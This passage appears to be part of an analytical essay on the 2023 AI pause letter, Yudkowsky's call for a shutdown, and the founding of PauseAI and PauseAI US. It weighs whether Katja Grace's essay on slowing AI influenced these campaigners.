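The pause letter's signatories had varied motives. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed a sample of early signatories, who read and approved the descriptions of their views. Struckman and Kupiec found that some wanted to hurry slow-moving regulators and others wanted the public to pay attention. Many thought popular accounts were wrong to portray AI as either an existential threat or a miraculous solution to everything, so they were hardly the audience Grace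 had in mind.

Most signatories had no part in writing the letter, so they can't explain where it came from. Their number grew from more than 1,100 on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported the letter, to 27,565 by 5 May. The letter had worldwide coverage and famous signatories, such as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, so people could find it and sign it without having heard of Grace.

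### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In TIME he wrote that it understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little, although he thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of computer chips used for training, track sales of those chips, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He also said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

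Yudkowsky considered a six-month pause almost useless because he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could reasonably take thirty years or more. He also thought researchers would have to succeed at the first serious attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

Grace's essay had cited Yudkowsky as worried that spreading fear would alienate the AI companies, yet his call for a shutdown appeared in TIME, a magazine with millions of readers. He explained that friends had recently told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing that AI might cause extinction, responded "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He wrote that such people deserved to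 hear how bad things were.

Grace had made a very similar argument when she described strangers taking the danger seriously, and she could have been one of the friends. But Yudkowsky didn't name them, and several people in his and Grace's circle could have told him the same thing. The two worked at the same institute, so he could also have heard her views without reading the essay.

Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment probably mattered too. The goodwill of AI companies is worth protecting if they might build AI safely, but by April 2022 he thought humanity was very likely doomed anyway, so he had much less to lose by offending them.

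It is less clear that Yudkowsky's view of coordination had changed. He had said in 2021 that no plausible amount of coordination would solve the problem, and his call for a shutdown is compatible with that remark because a shutdown needed far more coordination than most people would have called plausible. He had certainly become more willing to make the demand publicly. Soares, who also worked at MIRI, signed the pause letter that Yudkowsky had declined to sign.

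### Grace's own part

Grace signed the pause letter after some thought. She told Hear This Idea that if the letter failed but got a lot of attention, it would help "the next iteration of trying to pause things". Someone deciding whether to write such a letter might worry that its failure would make a pause look hopeless, but once the letter existed, she thought the only question was whether she wanted it to have more support.

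This sounds like someone judging another group's project. The interviewer said her essay had "preempted" the letter, but that means it came first, and Grace didn't claim to have inspired the letter.

One worry about the letter was that safety advocates would use up their credibility on an early pause and have none left when it mattered. Grace thought credibility was more like the stake in a bet, because advocates who won a pause and turned out to be right would have more influence the next time. She expected AI to keep looking alarming. She also thought it would be easier to slow a technology before specific people were expecting to make "piles of money" from it the next year.

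When her interviewers asked whether advocates should move opinion in small steps, Grace favoured asking for something close to what the advocates actually wanted, especially if time was short. Proposals that seem wild can shift the Overton window in a way that proposals already inside it may not. By that reasoning, Yudkowsky's article was at least as useful as the letter, whatever its chances of becoming policy. She also suggested considering what would happen if the United States slowed down without waiting for China. Giving up an apparent advantage would credibly signal that Americans really believed in the danger, and China might then start to worry too.

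Grace's own article in TIME came two months after the letter, so it can't have influenced the letter. In it, she compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person sprints despite knowing the ice might break, because Bob might sprint less carefully. The article took her argument against racing to far more people than her blog could, after the letter and Yudkowsky had made a pause a public issue.

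### The survey of AI researchers

Grace also influenced the debate through AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers, which she ran in the summer of 2022, before she published the essay. The survey was the source of the median estimate of 5–10% for the chance of extinction, which varied with the wording of the question. For one wording, nearly half of the more than 550 people who answered it gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome.

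Samuel used that last figure in Vox, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology used it in "The A.I. Dilemma", a March 2023 talk. Harris and Raskin both signed the pause letter, though the letter doesn't cite the survey. Grace put the figure in the second paragraph of her TIME article.

The survey showed that many experts were worried, but it contained no argument for slowing down. Someone could accept the figure and conclude, as most of the AI safety community had for years, that the world needed more alignment research. Anyone who signed the letter because of the survey was responding to Grace's work, but not to her essay. The survey's influence is hard to separate from the essay's, though, because Vox gave its readers the figure first and Grace's arguments afterwards.

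## What moved the founders of PauseAI and PauseAI US?

Two months after the pause letter, Joep Meindertsma began street protests for its main demand. Meindertsma, then 31, was a Dutch database engineer who ran a software company and had co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving people in political decisions. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger from AI. Press coverage at the time put the launch in late April. Holly Elmore, an American biologist, began campaigning for a pause that same spring and later founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Both have explained at length why they started, and neither credits Grace's essay.

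### Meindertsma's two months of grief

A talk by Nick Bostrom first drew Meindertsma to AI safety. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that for about seven years he had found the subject interesting but abstract. He didn't expect the danger to arrive in his lifetime, and he regarded it as somebody else's problem. When GPT-3 and then GPT-4 came out, he started to feel that it could happen soon. Around the launch of GPT-4 he cried every few days for perhaps two months, which he later compared to the grief of someone coming to terms with a dangerous diagnosis.

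Meaker (2023) gives a slightly different account in *SAFETY FIRST*, a profile for WIRED. She writes that he had followed AI for only a couple of years, and that the release of ChatGPT set off his worry. In both accounts, he already took the risk seriously when new products frightened him.

That makes him similar to the reader Grace had in mind, who believed in the danger but had done nothing to slow AI down. Grace thought bad reasoning about arms races and coordination held such people back, but Meindertsma says he simply hadn't felt the danger. He suspects that many people go into denial because they see no way to protect themselves, and that bad news is easier to believe when it comes with something to do. He wanted PauseAI to give people something to do, even if it was only designing a poster.

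If he remembers the dates correctly, the pause letter appeared during those two months. The letter inspired PauseAI's name, according to Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Goldman adds that the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, though funding in 2026 can't explain a decision made in 2023.

PauseAI's first protest, by its own count, drew seven people to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May, though an early list on its website includes two slightly earlier protests, at DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco. PauseAI (2023) explained on its page for the Brussels protest that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was "locked in a race" with companies such as Google and Anthropic. The pause letter had used almost the same words about AI labs. The phrase is too common to prove that PauseAI borrowed it, but the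 similarity fits with the origin of the group's name.

### Did Grace's work reach PauseAI?

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Meindertsma mentions neither Grace nor AI Impacts, although it covers his motives, his case for a pause and the main objections. In December 2025, PauseAI's reading list, *Learn why AI safety matters*, also left out Grace's essay. It recommended dozens of books, articles, podcasts and courses, including Yudkowsky's TIME article and Samuel's Vox article.

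Her ideas could still reach PauseAI's members indirectly. The Vox article contains much of her argument, and the list links to AGI Safety Fundamentals, apparently the programme whose governance course assigned the essay. But the list dates from 2025, so it is poor evidence of what Meindertsma had read by spring 2023.

His silence isn't strong evidence either, since few people in an interview name everything they have read. The difference between his argument and Grace's is more telling. When his interviewer asked about reckless developers who would ignore a pause, Meindertsma said he expected them to carry on unless governments made it hard to do so. Grace had answered the same objection by saying that racing might not be in the developers' own interests.

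His solution was to control the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the chips used for training the largest systems, with equipment from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the chips are Nvidia's. He thought that with so few companies involved, governments could track sales and keep powerful hardware away from anyone trying to evade the pause. Grace had also suggested restricting computing power, but so had many others, and the idea also appeared in the pause letter.

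### Elmore and the polls

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, and according to the London Futurists podcast, she studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She had heard about AI safety through effective altruism for about ten years. She put the chance of extinction or something worse at 20–40% and considered AI the top threat, but saw no clear role for someone without technical skills.

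Holly Elmore said in an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that she hadn't worked on AI until April 2023, "with the FLI [Future of Life Institute] pause letter". She also cites the letter in her profile on the institute's website, *Holly Elmore*, writing that after it she saw a way to help that nobody was trying.

The polls that followed the letter mattered at least as much to Elmore. In the week after its release, YouGov asked American adults about a pause on AI research, and 58–61% supported one, depending on how the question described it. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. Elmore had always heard that the public couldn't understand the issue, and that anyone who raised it with politicians would look crazy and lose influence. She thought this had once been true, but the polls convinced her that it no longer was.

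People can tell a pollster that they support something they will never vote for. In one well-known survey, almost half of American adults backed a ban on factory farming, but when researchers repeated it, support was closer to 15%. Support for a pause fell by only seven to ten points. In late August 2023, another poll still found 58% in favour of a six-month pause.

Elmore is therefore describing a shift in public opinion, and she doesn't credit it to Grace. She told The Inside View that strangers readily grasped the danger, and guessed that ChatGPT had served as a warning. But she also said the polls had "revealed" a sensible attitude, which suggests that the public may have been receptive all along. A poll taken after both ChatGPT and the letter can't show which explanation is right.

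Grace had said much the same about strangers in her essay, but her evidence was a handful of conversations. Elmore had national polls that didn't exist when Grace was writing, and they gave Elmore a reason to campaign whether or not she had read the essay.

### What researchers told Elmore

Elmore's memories of the AI safety community suggest that restraint had not become fully respectable there. In *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a February 2024 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, she said that the institute would never have published the pause letter if it had listened to "what everybody was telling them in the community".

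Elmore recalled that when the letter came out, people didn't yet know what everyone else would think of it. Some said that of course they would pause if they could, but had assumed it was impossible. Others strongly disliked the idea, and some made nasty, "knee-jerk" attempts to shame its supporters, implying that only an outsider could think it was any good. Elmore faced some of this herself because she was still working on animal welfare. She began spending her free time asking people why a pause wouldn't work, and says she persisted because their answers were so bad.

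A few people told Elmore outright that they supported alignment but not a pause because they didn't want to die before advanced AI put an end to death. Grace had suspected this motive in her essay.

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, a June 2026 retrospective, Elmore writes that the experts around her in Berkeley called a pause "all but impossible, technically and politically" when she began organising. They accepted the polls but said that the public didn't care much about the issue, and they considered extinction too weird a subject for a mass movement.

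This seems to conflict with the account of the LessWrong reviewer who remembered that they and many others had greatly shifted their strategy around the time of Grace's essay, but both could be right. Grace had asked people to think about slowing AI down, and an expert who responds to a proposed pause with arguments about overhang has done that. Elmore wanted a public campaign for a worldwide halt, a much bigger request. She also told The Inside View that many organisations did not oppose PauseAI, though people assumed they did. Some of her contacts just wanted her to wait for a "warning shot", an alarming incident that would rouse the public. So by the spring of 2023, it may have been embarrassing to demand restraint in public even though wanting it in private was respectable.

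There are good reasons to discount some of Elmore's testimony. She didn't work on AI before April 2023, so she isn't well placed to compare the community before and after Grace's essay. "Everybody" must be an exaggeration, because the institute consulted AI experts on the letter and the executive director of MIRI signed it. She is also a campaigner, and a story in which the experts were wrong helps her cause. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira introduces her as someone who accuses respected figures in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, of selling out.

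Still, Elmore's account has some support. The host of the institute's podcast said, before she did, that people interested in AI had long treated a pause as a non-option. Elmore had also described the community's resistance by early 2024, so her 2026 account isn't purely hindsight.

Her retrospective also gives a reason to be careful with everyone's memories. The "amnesia" in its title is people's tendency to forget that they held views that have since gone out of fashion. Someone who accepted restraint only after the pause letter might sincerely remember accepting it months earlier. The LessWrong reviewer seems less prone to this than most, because they admitted being very hesitant when they read Grace's draft. Elmore thinks she has less of this amnesia than other people, but that is hard to check.

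### From a suggestion to a demand

Grace had written that not building the dangerous machines was "worthy of at least consideration". Five months later, PauseAI wanted governments to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared". Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that the pause should last until developers could build the largest systems in a provably safe way. By this he meant a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. He didn't know how to build such a system and wasn't convinced anyone could.

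Elmore accepts that a pause on those terms might never end. She calls for an "indefinite global pause", ideally under a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She doesn't think campaigners need to give companies conditions for resuming work, because the companies should have to show that their products are safe.

PauseAI demanded an open-ended halt, which Grace had listed as one of her three meanings of "slowing down" but hadn't recommended.

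Meindertsma's main argument for a pause is that it can be undone, while superhuman AI can't. He thought there was already more than a 1% chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous system, and that this was enough to justify stopping. The argument doesn't depend on who would win an AI race. Its weak point is overhang, because of which ending a pause would not return the world to where it was.

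Elmore answered this by telling the Future of Life Institute that chip makers wouldn't stockpile chips for data centres that had stopped buying them, and that many engineers would find other jobs. She also recalled that Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts had looked for overhangs in other technologies and hadn't really found any. This is a documented case of Grace's organisation influencing a pause campaigner, but through a later report rather than the essay. Elmore conceded that algorithms would keep improving during a pause, but took this as a reason to start early, while AI was still well short of the danger point, so that someone who broke the rules couldn't reach it straight away.

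On China, she sounds much more like Grace. She asked why, if your neighbour is building a bomb that could blow up, you would start building one that could blow up in your own face. She also argued that if the United States paused and China destroyed the world a year later, everyone would at least have had the extra year. This is close to Grace's idea of a suicide race. But the interview took place more than a year after the essay, and the argument is easy to think of independently.

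Grace's games don't support Elmore's position that the United States should pause whatever China does. With Grace's numbers, holding back alone makes sense only if the chance of ruin is above 90%, but Elmore's estimate when she started was 20–40%. Elmore needs a further assumption, such as that a second racer adds to the danger or brings it closer, or that an American pause would persuade China to follow. She makes the second argument, saying that the country in the lead should be willing to go first.

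### The view from 2026

Elmore's retrospective is mostly about how far opinion has moved since she started. She writes that Americans now rank the danger from AI as more important than abortion or guns. She quotes former senator Mitt Romney calling extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". She also describes the White House using export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which she considers a partial pause. The pause can't have lasted, since Anthropic released a newer version of Fable in November.

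People inside the AI companies have started asking for restraint too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though Amodei opposes a general pause. These calls came more than three and a half years after Grace's essay, so their timing is not evidence that the essay influenced them.
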